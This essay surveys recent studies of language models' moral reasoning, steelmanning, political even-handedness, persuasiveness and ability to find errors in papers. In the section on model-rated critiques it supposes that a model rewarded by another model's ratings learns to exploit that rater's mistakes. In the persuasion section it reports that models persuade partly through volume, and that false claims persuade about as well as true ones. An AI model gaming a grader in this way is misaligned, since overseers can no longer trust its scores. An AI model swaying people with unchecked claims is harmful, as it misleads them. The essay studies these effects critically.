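Chiu and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas and graded the thinking separately from the final answer. The table below shows some of the results. The last column shows the thinking score divided by the average length in thousands of characters, because longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion.

| Model | Thinking | Final answer | Thinking, adjusted for length |
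|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 70.3 | 75.4 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.8 | 77.6 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 64.5 | 72.9 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0 | 75.6 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 73.2 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 65.5 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 74.3 | 13.3 |

The ranking depends heavily on the grading criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 has one of the lowest scores for thinking but the highest when the scoring penalizes length. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes last for thinking but beats GPT-5 on final answers.

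Chiu and colleagues then compared the scores with results from AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming), Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge and reasoning) and Chatbot Arena (user preference). The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for the thinking and from −0.12 to 0.43 for the final answers. They conclude that skill at mathematics, code and science doesn't predict moral reasoning.

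The data are too limited for such a firm conclusion. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. All 14 were also reasoning models, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning training helped.

Another problem with the scores for thinking is that companies such as Google and OpenAI usually publish only a summary of it, as Chiu and colleagues acknowledge, so a low score may reflect a poor summary. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model that excels at mathematics and code but reasons badly about morals, because its thinking met only 26.9% of the criteria for logical process. But its final answers met 67.5% of them, slightly above the average for the 14 models.

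### Zhu and Lazar's reply

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are, because the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good response might mention, while the models wrote ordinary answers, which aren't expected to contain every relevant point.

They therefore gave models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas. GPT-oss-120b then checked which of the human criteria matched a point in the model's rubric. The table compares the weighted share of the human criteria that each model's rubrics covered with the score of that model's ordinary answers.

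| Model | Captured by the model's rubric | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Next, Zhu and Lazar counted the points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. They used 100 dilemmas, chosen because the humans had an unusually large number of unmatched points. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only a model's rubric contained and 2,542 that only the human one did.

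In one of these dilemmas, a music journalist has to decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's rubric included the points that another journalist might write the feature anyway and that the rest of the band may be blameless. GPT-5.4's was the only rubric to include the points that the journalist's years as a fan could bias the decision and that an editor could help.

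Finally, they argue that many of the human criteria break the benchmark's rules. Chiu and colleagues had told the philosophers to write criteria that most good responses would meet, regardless of their line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and proposed new wording for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. Together the two models changed 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points.

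For a case about someone reluctant to take medication, one of the original criteria required the response to explain that refusing would leave the therapist without a clear way forward. That point is reasonable, but many good answers would leave it out. The new version requires only that the response address the practical implications of refusing, including for later treatment.

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending something that fits the result. They think their experiments show that models have the first three. They are more cautious about the fourth, since a rubric doesn't test whether an argument is coherent or contains fallacies.

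### Naming a consideration and weighing it

The reply is right that an ordinary answer can omit a point its author knows. It also gives good reason to think that some of the original criteria were too narrow. But the small models' results suggest that writing a rubric is easy. Llama 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and Mistral 7B, which dates from 2023, was almost as good. None of the four small models is a reasoning model, so models could do this task without reasoning training.

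A long list also captures more than a short one. In a separate sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, compared with 23 for the philosophers. Some criteria, such as weighing competing values, fit almost any dilemma. Counting how many human criteria a model's rubric for a *different* dilemma appears to capture would be a useful check. Zhu and Lazar's other matching method, which compares wording, found close matches for only 53.5% of the human points. It probably misses many paraphrases, but the yes-or-no judge may be too generous.

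The number of points that only models made is less impressive given their content. Zhu and Lazar had another model sort these points, and it put 45% under practical wisdom or framing, a category that includes presenting the dilemma in a balanced way and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Only 15% mainly concerned consequences, harm or benefit, compared with 36% of the points that only humans made. The philosophers' extra points seem more specific to the case than the models'.

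It is unclear whether any of these results measure how well models weigh moral considerations. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of human-written and model-written criteria that make much the same point, and found that models' answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%. They attribute the gap to the human criteria's fussier wording, which sometimes seems right. In a case about taking a German shepherd to college, an answer failed a philosopher's criterion that it "honestly" assess whether a small room would suit the dog, but met a model-written criterion that it consider the animal's welfare.

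In another pair, the extra wording matters. A scientist is considering whether to retract a paper against the first author's wishes. The philosopher's criterion required the response to consider the legal risks and explain how they affect the reasoning, while the model's criterion only required it to acknowledge them. The response met the model's criterion but failed the philosopher's because it named the risks without weighing them. Treating this difference as a fault of wording removes what is most important for the test to measure.

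The rewritten test also leaves little room for models to differ. Five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely met 52% to 59% of the changed criteria before the rewrite and 94% to 97% after it. Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model without reasoning training, now scores 89.0, compared with 89.9 for GPT-5.4 and 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. Small models may be nearly as good at moral reasoning as the best ones, but this would be easier to believe if philosophers had rewritten the criteria. Models flagged the criteria, rewrote them, reviewed the changes and scored the answers, and two of the models involved, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also tested.

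Even before the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7 on the public dilemmas, about the same as GPT-5.4's 70.2. The four older small models scored much lower, so ordinary answers to these dilemmas have improved, but Gemma's result shows that a model doesn't need reasoning training to do well on this measure.

Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is worse than a person would get. Chiu and colleagues' data contain a rough comparison. To test the rubrics, they had expert philosophers write careful arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. These arguments scored about 54, while the models' final answers averaged 72 but were much longer. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, the philosophers score roughly 18 and the models 16. This result gives little support to the view that models are bad at the task, but it may only mean that meeting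 a long list of criteria isn't what philosophers do when they argue well.

### Bad smells and moral verdicts

Someone who weighs considerations well should ignore the ones that don't matter. Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar effect in language models.

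They put short, unrelated stories before a moral question. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. The model then chose between two actions, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run or ignoring them. Its score was the probability it gave to the action that follows a common moral rule, divided by the total probability it gave to both actions.

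Unpleasant stories lowered this score in all four models tested, most of all in Llama 3.2 3B. Even in cases with a clearly better action, Llama's score fell by over 30% on average compared with no story. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered its score too. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average fall for any model was a little over 10%, so much of the 30% fall probably comes from putting a long, unrelated passage before a one-sentence dilemma.

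Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was more stable, and the stories had no statistically significant effect when it judged other people's behaviour instead of choosing an action itself. The main experiment also limited the output to three tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

Shaw and colleagues ran a smaller test with reasoning switched on. In the clear cases, reasoning reduced the effect of the stories but didn't eliminate it. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger in two models. The chain of thought from one model, Qwen3 4B, suggests why. After a story about a messy roommate, it speculated that the user might be in a bad mood and used this to predict what the user would do. The model seems to have answered a question about what someone should do partly by predicting what they would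 do, and more reasoning can't fix that unless the model distinguishes the two questions.

### Moral verdicts with thinking on and off

The most direct comparison is *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), by the independent researcher Sai Sourabh Madur. Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios with thinking off (or at its minimum, for Gemini) and again with a light thinking setting. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. He also asked the models which ethical theory their answer relied on.

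| Model | Average thinking, in tokens | Verdicts that changed | Named theories that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because a model's three answers within one mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. For every model, thinking changed the theory it named more often than the verdict. The model may have reached the same verdict for a new reason, or the theory it named may never have been closely connected to the verdict. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, so its row is weak evidence of what long thinking would do.

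Madur also found that thinking brought the five models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed. The average number of pairs of models in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But he had picked those scenarios because the models disagreed about them the first time, and some of that disagreement would disappear in any second run. Agreement over all 100 scenarios hardly changed, so thinking must have created almost as much new disagreement on the other 79 as it removed on the 21.

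Thinking may have made some verdicts more consistent. Madur included ten scenarios in three versions each, differing only in a detail such as a person's race, religion or age. With thinking, the number of scenarios that received inconsistent verdicts fell from three to one for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from two to one for GPT-5.5. The numbers are tiny, and in a similar test with reworded scenarios, Claude and DeepSeek each had one pair on which they were inconsistent only with thinking. The scenarios also have no agreed answers, and no ethicists checked them, so a changed verdict could be an improvement or a mistake.

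### Performance and competence

Suppose a model tells the expedition leader to turn back. It might have responded to the danger to Alex, or it might have learned that stories about altitude sickness usually favour caution. The advice is the same either way, but a model that relies on the pattern could give very bad advice in a case that only looks like those stories.

Philosophers call the first kind of success competence and the second mere performance. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Julia Haas and colleagues, sets out how one might test for competence. According to Zhu and Lazar, Haas and colleagues argue that acceptable outputs aren't enough and that evidence of genuine moral understanding is lacking. Zhu and Lazar accept that the distinction raises deep questions and that their own results don't settle whether models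 reach judgements for the right reasons. They object to papers that claim to have measured a failure of moral reasoning but that, in Zhu and Lazar's view, measured poor prompting and narrow rubrics.

One can test an adviser's competence by changing the details of a case. A competent adviser should reconsider if Alex's confusion turned out to be a joke, but not if Alex's jacket changed colour. The results with irrelevant stories are evidence against competence, at least in small models. But the experiments on cinnamon rolls and lawnmowers would be evidence against people's competence too, so a standard that demands complete immunity to irrelevant influences would probably exclude most human advisers.

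In another experiment, Chiu and colleagues replaced three models' thinking with an expert's argument for the opposite choice, and the models switched sides 81% to 92% of the time. When the expert's argument supported the model's original choice, the choice changed only 1% to 10% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the thinking guides the answer. The result is also worrying for anyone who wants a model to judge arguments, because a good argument for either side was usually enough to make the model choose that side. The dilemmas were meant to be close, so switching wasn't always a mistake, but someone who weighed both arguments would presumably switch less often.

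Reliable performance would be enough for many purposes. A person who wants a list of things to consider before leaving a job doesn't need to know whether the model understands any of them. Competence matters more when the model gives a verdict on an unfamiliar case and nobody has time to check its reasons.

### Is there an expert standard?

MoReBench, like the project to rate philosophical critiques, rests on the hope that experts who disagree about a conclusion can still agree about the quality of the reasoning. Chiu and colleagues tested this with expert arguments on 30 dilemmas. One group of experts argued for one choice and a second group for the other. Their best arguments scored 53 and 55, a difference that could easily be chance, while deliberately weaker arguments got significantly different scores from good ones. So the rubrics can separate good reasoning from bad, and they don't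 obviously favour one side.

But the weights are moral judgements. In the Himalayan case, a response earns 3 points for explaining that turning back might deprive future patients of a treatment. A philosopher who thinks a leader's duty to the team comes first might give that consideration much less weight. A response also loses 3 points for claiming that either choice is universally correct, although some moral philosophers would defend that claim. Chiu and colleagues told reviewers to remove criteria that rest on controversial moral views, but assigning weights seems to require relying on some.

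MoReBench's data can't show how far two philosophers agree when they write rubrics independently, because the second expert edited the first one's list instead of starting a new one. Knowing this would help in interpreting Zhu and Lazar's experiment. If a second philosopher would include about 85% of the first one's points, the models they tested are already as good as the experts at listing considerations. If the figure were 98%, the models would still be missing things that experts find obvious.

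## Can models state the best case for a view?

Current models can argue at length for either side of most political questions, and they know the standard arguments in moral philosophy fairly well. It is less clear whether they can find the strongest case for a view, because most published tests measure something easier, such as whether a model stays within a moral theory or gives two parties equal help.

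### Two tests of a steelman

People who hold a view should accept a good steelman of it as a statement of what they think, and informed critics should find the steelman harder to answer than the version they usually hear.

Suppose a town is arguing about speed cameras, and the usual case against them is that they exist to make money. Supporters can answer this with a year of crash figures. A stronger case might be that narrowing the road slows every driver all day, while a camera slows drivers for only two hundred metres and fines rich and poor drivers the same amount. This is harder to answer, and most opponents of cameras would probably gladly adopt it. The claim that the town should put cameras only where crashes are common is harder still to answer, but it isn't a steelman of the opponents' view, because people who want no cameras don't believe it.

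In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to measure how well people can state a view as its holders would. He called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Someone writes as if they held a view they reject, and people who do hold it try to tell the imitation from genuine statements. If the judges read ten genuine statements and ten imitations and sort only about half of them correctly, they have done no better than guessing, and the imitators pass.

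Caplan's test is a good way to catch caricatures, but it favours statements that sound typical. An imitator can pass by repeating a side's favourite slogans, including the weak ones, and an unusually careful argument can fail because few supporters write that way. For a steelman, it would be better to ask people who hold the view whether they would endorse the statement. The test also leaves out the view's critics. Researchers could give critics the usual version of the argument and the new one, ask for their best reply to each, and have other experts judge how strong the replies are.

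### Arguing within a moral theory

MoReBench-Theory, a smaller companion to the moral reasoning benchmark *MOREBENCH*, requires a model to reason as a follower of one named theory would. It has 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Followers of different theories might reason differently about, for example, whether someone who has promised to help a friend move house should accept a well-paid shift at work instead.

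- Kantian deontology asks whether the person could want everyone to break promises in such cases.
- Benthamite act utilitarianism adds up the pleasure and pain of everyone affected.
- Aristotelian virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do.
- Scanlonian contractualism asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule that allows breaking the promise.
- Gauthierian contractarianism asks which rules self-interested people would agree to because each of them gains.

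Contractualism and contractarianism are easy to confuse, so distinguishing them probably takes more than a general impression of each theory. Philosophers wrote each rubric by reasoning only within the assigned theory, and a model judge graded the tested models' thinking against it.

The models averaged 65.9 on Kantian cases, 64.8 on utilitarian ones, 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on contractarianism. The researchers suggest that the models' training data included more about the Kantian and utilitarian theories, or that training on people's preferences favours them. But each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, and the statistical test seems to have compared only the models' averages. The lower scores on virtue ethics could also be due to the philosophers writing stricter rubrics for it. The differences between models are also hard to interpret. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored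 27.9 and Qwen3 235B scored 74.7, but the judge again received only a summary of Gemini's thinking.

A high score shows that a model is faithful to a theory. That is close to what the theory's supporters would ask for, although the philosophers who wrote the rubrics may not have been supporters themselves. But a faithful argument can still be easy to refute. For example, a model could give a perfectly utilitarian argument for taking the shift that relies on a silly estimate of the friend's disappointment, and a critic could refute it in one sentence.

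### Reconstructing a published argument

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested models on the more basic skill of setting out the premises and conclusion of an argument that philosophers have already made. They had Qwen3.7-Max extract arguments from three articles in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and expert reviewers removed about a third of them. In some questions the model has to supply the conclusion from the premises, and in others the premises from the conclusion.

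One example concerns the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user the greatest possible pleasure but cuts them off from reality. The conclusion is that pleasure isn't the only thing valuable in itself. The reference answer has three premises, which come to this:

1. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine.
2. It isn't irrational to refuse it.
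3. Refusing is rational because things like friendship and knowledge are valuable apart from the pleasure they bring.

A model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matches the tested model's claims with the reference claims. The score combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match, with recall, the share of the reference claims that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

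A model that offers five conclusions, one of them correct, has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues read Claude Opus 4.5's chain of thought to check whether the models were refusing to argue for theories they had learned to resist, and found that it was attempting the task. Some of the lost points came from listing too many conclusions, and others from splitting a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two claims, neither of which the judge would match with the original.

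They then changed the instructions and tested five newer models. The largest gains came from telling a model how many premises to supply.

| Model | F1 when listing all premises | F1 when told the number | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.488 | 0.665 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.519 | 0.679 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.510 | 0.662 | 0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.461 | 0.604 | 0.143 |

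Kierans and colleagues attribute a large share of the low scores to the format and framing of the task. This table is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the number of premises is also a hint, since deciding how many claims an argument needs is part of reconstructing it. Adding a short explanation of what counts as an argument is a cleaner test, because it reveals nothing about the particular answer. When the question also named the moral theory, this explanation raised three models' scores by 0.07 to 0.11 and barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With one fixed set of instructions for every model, again including the number of premises, the average over all questions rose from 0.51 to 0.58. So the format explains part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

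In another experiment, the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage from the questions that ask for a conclusion. Scores barely fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.13 to 0.27. The models apparently knew these arguments already, and the passage gave them extra claims to list by mistake. To give the best case for a view with no encyclopedia article, a model needs to be able to build an argument instead of remembering one.

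A faithful reconstruction also isn't always the best case for a view. In the experience machine example, premise 3 more or less states the conclusion, so a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure has value in itself, would reject it. Premises 1 and 2 establish the conclusion on their own without assuming it. A model that gave only those two would state a better argument but score only 0.8, because its recall would be 2/3.

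Nobody knows what a philosopher would score on this test. The judge agreed only moderately with a human rater (Cohen's kappa of about 0.52).

### When one model rates another's arguments

LMCA, the collection of expert-rated philosophical critiques, can also be used to score new arguments. Cooper and colleagues start from a position that has, for example, three rated critiques. Model A writes a fourth, and model B rates it after reading the rubric and the three rated critiques. Cooper and colleagues call B's ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figure, and they don't yet count this skill in their index.

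The examples show model B how the experts applied the rubric to this same position. In the Aunt Dahlia case, the examples would include the experts' near-zero score for the critique that read an "ought" into premise 1, so B should mark down a new critique that makes the same mistake. But if A makes a mistake that none of the examples covers, B has to detect it without their help.

The ratings become circular when no outside check could show them to be wrong. Claude Opus 4 rated the Aunt Dahlia critique 0.9. If it had also written the critique, one misunderstanding would have produced both the bad argument and the high rating. Using a different model as B helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Training would make the problem worse. A developer who rewards A for high ratings from B teaches A to exploit B's mistakes, so the ratings would rise whether or not the critiques improved.

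The expert ratings are also circular, though less so. Emery Cooper rechecked her ratings only where she and the best model judges disagreed most, so she would never have reviewed a mistake that she shared with the models. The best protection is for experts to rate a sample of A's new critiques without seeing B's ratings. Cooper and colleagues have already found critiques that their best judges wrongly rated highly, which suggests that this check would be worth the time.

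A good critique is also only part of steelmanning. It can show that one argument for a view fails without giving any positive reason to hold the opposite view. LMCA's method could test steelmanning more directly if a model rewrote a position and critics attacked both versions. If experts scored the best attack on the original 0.8 and the best attack on the rewrite 0.4, the rewrite would be harder to rebut. People who hold the position would still have to confirm that the rewrite expressed their view.

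### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies also test how their models handle opposing political views, and they have been under pressure to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its results as the Trump administration stepped up a campaign against what it calls "woke AI". A month earlier, OpenAI had published a test with a different design.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
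|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 prompts on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics |
| What varies | Five versions of each question, from charged liberal to charged conservative | The side that the user wants help with |
| What counts | Five kinds of bias | Equal help for both sides, mention of opposing views, refusals |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that might ask for help with the Democratic position on healthcare and then the Republican one. A grader compares the depth, engagement and evidence in the two answers. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the method, defines the score as the share of pairs that the grader rates as even-handed.

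| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Switching on extended thinking in the Claude models didn't significantly improve the results. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%, so the test can no longer show much improvement.

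OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer for bias from 0 (least) to 1 (most). The reasoning model o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. Bias appeared mainly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

In both cases a company's own model graded the answers. Anthropic checked this by having GPT-5 regrade some of them, and the two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The models agreed more often, but they could share a mistaken idea of balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer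 doesn't help someone who wants the best case for a view.

These tests mainly measure equal treatment. Anthropic's grader compares the evidence on the two sides, which gives some indication of their relative strength, but two equally weak essays would pass, and an excellent essay paired with a good one might fail. OpenAI's test is even less informative about strength, because its criterion on one-sided coverage doesn't apply when the user asks for a one-sided explanation, such as a steelman.

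Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If nine good studies support one side of a question and one supports the other, a model writing an essay for each side can make the two cases look equally strong only by leaving evidence out of the first essay or exaggerating it in the second.

Anthropic says Claude should be able to pass the ideological Turing test. In a direct test, Republicans would judge the Republican answers and Democrats the Democratic ones, but here Claude graded both. A study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors comes closer in one respect, because users did the judging. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. But noticing a slant in an answer is different from judging whether it states one's own view well.

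### Strong arguments and persuasive ones

A strong argument gives good reasons to believe its conclusion, while a persuasive one gets people to believe it. The difference matters because models have become very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

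The human debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, a model raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The changes in attitude had mostly worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

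The models' advantage seems to come largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had by then practised against the AI. The limit also cut the checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of *accurate* claims for 75%.

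The experiment can't show that the claims persuaded people, since the limit changed speed, length and the number of claims all at once. A case with more true and relevant facts may also be stronger, so being persuaded by the number of facts isn't always a mistake. But people were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (r = 0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

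People also rated the limited model's arguments as about 12 points weaker. If a developer tests steelmen by asking ordinary readers how strong they seem, the model whose arguments contain the most material may score highest. Judges need enough time and knowledge to check what they read, which is why the critics' side of the steelman test needs informed critics.

### A tool that argues every side well

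Someone who asks a model to argue only one side may come to agree with that side. In the persuasion experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to a model, and they might have moved the other way if the model had argued the opposite. Anyone using a model to make up their mind should therefore read the case for at least two views, preferably with each case answering the other.

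Excellent cases for two opposing views can still mislead readers by making a lopsided question look close. A lawyer can write a good brief for a client who is plainly in the wrong, and a judge who read both sides' briefs but couldn't check the facts would mostly learn which lawyer was more skilled. Having a model write both cases helps by removing that difference in skill, but readers still have to find out which facts are true and how much they matter.

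That is a reason to keep the cases short. If each claim takes three minutes to check, 37 claims take nearly two hours and 12 take just over half an hour. A length limit would make the tool less persuasive, but it needn't make the arguments weaker, since the best three reasons for a view are often more useful to a reader than those three plus thirty others. It would also help reconcile two of Anthropic's aims. The company wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, but has also trained it not to produce rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", so Claude has to make a case strong without making it overwhelming.

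The company that runs the tool also decides which positions it will argue for, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could use this choice to tilt public debates. Tests of even-handedness are useful against this even though they don't measure the strength of arguments, because they are best at detecting when a model refuses to argue for one side or does so half-heartedly.

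## Can models audit an empirical analysis?

Models can do part of an audit well. They find many errors in sums, equations and proofs, and the best systems of 2026 found most of the errors that researchers had planted in recent papers. But an auditor also has to judge whether an assumption is plausible and how much a weakness matters, and few trials have tested models on these judgments. In the best-documented trial, about 15% of the models' criticisms were useful.

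### A checker for published papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. One copy of the model lists possible mistakes. A second copy checks the list, removes apparent false alarms, and labels a mistake "substantive" if it could change a result or seriously confuse a reader. Both are told not to comment on experimental design, novelty or writing. Checking a paper costs less than 50 cents.

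The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. The researchers examined all 316 flags in a random sample of 60 papers with at least one substantive flag, and confirmed 263. One paper falsely claimed that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is always positive semidefinite. In another, the checker found a gap in a proof, and a researcher then constructed a counterexample to the theorem. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as giving 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table.

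The false alarms often came from unusual notation or from the software that converts a PDF to text. In one paper, the software dropped a square root sign, which made a correct formula look wrong. The people who judged the flags had also built the checker, which may have made them generous, but the mistakes it flagged are fairly easy to confirm.

### Precision and recall

*Precision* is the share of a tool's flags that are real errors. This checker's precision is 263 / 316 = 83.2%. *Recall* is the share of the real errors that the tool flags. Measuring recall requires knowing all the errors in advance, so Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. Its recall was highest for errors in mathematics (67%) and lowest for wrong cross-references (54%).

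In the 60 sampled papers, the checker raised 316 flags (5.3 per paper), of which 53 (0.9 per paper) were false alarms. A reader doesn't know which flags are false, so they have to check them all. At ten minutes per flag, that takes 53 minutes per paper, including nine on false alarms. The other 4.4 flags per paper are real mistakes. If those are 60% of the total, another 2.9 per paper remain unflagged, but this estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

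A tool can have high precision and recall and still miss most of the serious errors, because minor errors are more common. Suppose 100 papers each contain six minor errors and one serious error, and a tool checking them raises 84 false alarms.

| | In the papers | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | 600 | 400 |
| Serious flaws | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 700 | 420 |

The tool's precision is 83% (420 / (420 + 84)) and its recall is 60% (420 / 700), the same as the GPT-5 checker's, but it misses 80 of the 100 serious flaws.

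Nobody knows whether the real checker is like this, since Bianchi and colleagues don't report recall separately for serious mistakes. It does find some of them. The researchers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, and the checker had labelled 62 of those substantive too. Someone who read only the flags with that label would have missed the other 24.

### Errors that break a paper's main claim

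In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested models only on serious errors. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the main claims of papers from a 2025 machine learning conference and rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. This gave them 713 papers with one planted error each. They then asked five models to list up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. The table shows how often the planted error was among the first one, three or ten passages.

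| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5 listed about 8.5 passages per paper. Someone checking its lists for 100 papers would read about 850 passages and find 39 of the planted errors, or one for every 22 passages. The other passages aren't necessarily all false alarms, because some may point to the same planted errors or to genuine mistakes in the original papers.

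These scores are low partly because Xi and colleagues discarded any error that the model that inserted it rated too easy or could find again. This filter removed 61% of the errors Gemini inserted and 93% of those GPT-5 inserted. FLAWS therefore tests models on hard errors, and its results don't show what share of ordinary errors a model would find.

In the main test, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that it had planted and that survived the filter, although it had already failed once to find each of them. The two attempts differed, since the main test used PDFs and counted matches more leniently, but a second search does seem to find errors that the first one missed.

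Natural errors are a more realistic test. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested five reasoning models on 245 papers that their authors had withdrawn with a note saying what was wrong. About four-fifths of the papers were in mathematics or physics. Each model could report up to five critical problems per paper. A report counted as a hit only if two model judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both matched it to the error in the authors' note. The judges also classified each reported problem as real or not, to estimate precision.

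| Model | Reports per paper | Found the authors' error | Estimated precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8 | 48.2% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3 | 39.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 38.4% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 4.7 | 38.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6 | 11.0% | 36.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest precision and by far the lowest hit rate. It found nothing wrong with 65% of the papers, although their authors had withdrawn every one because of an error.

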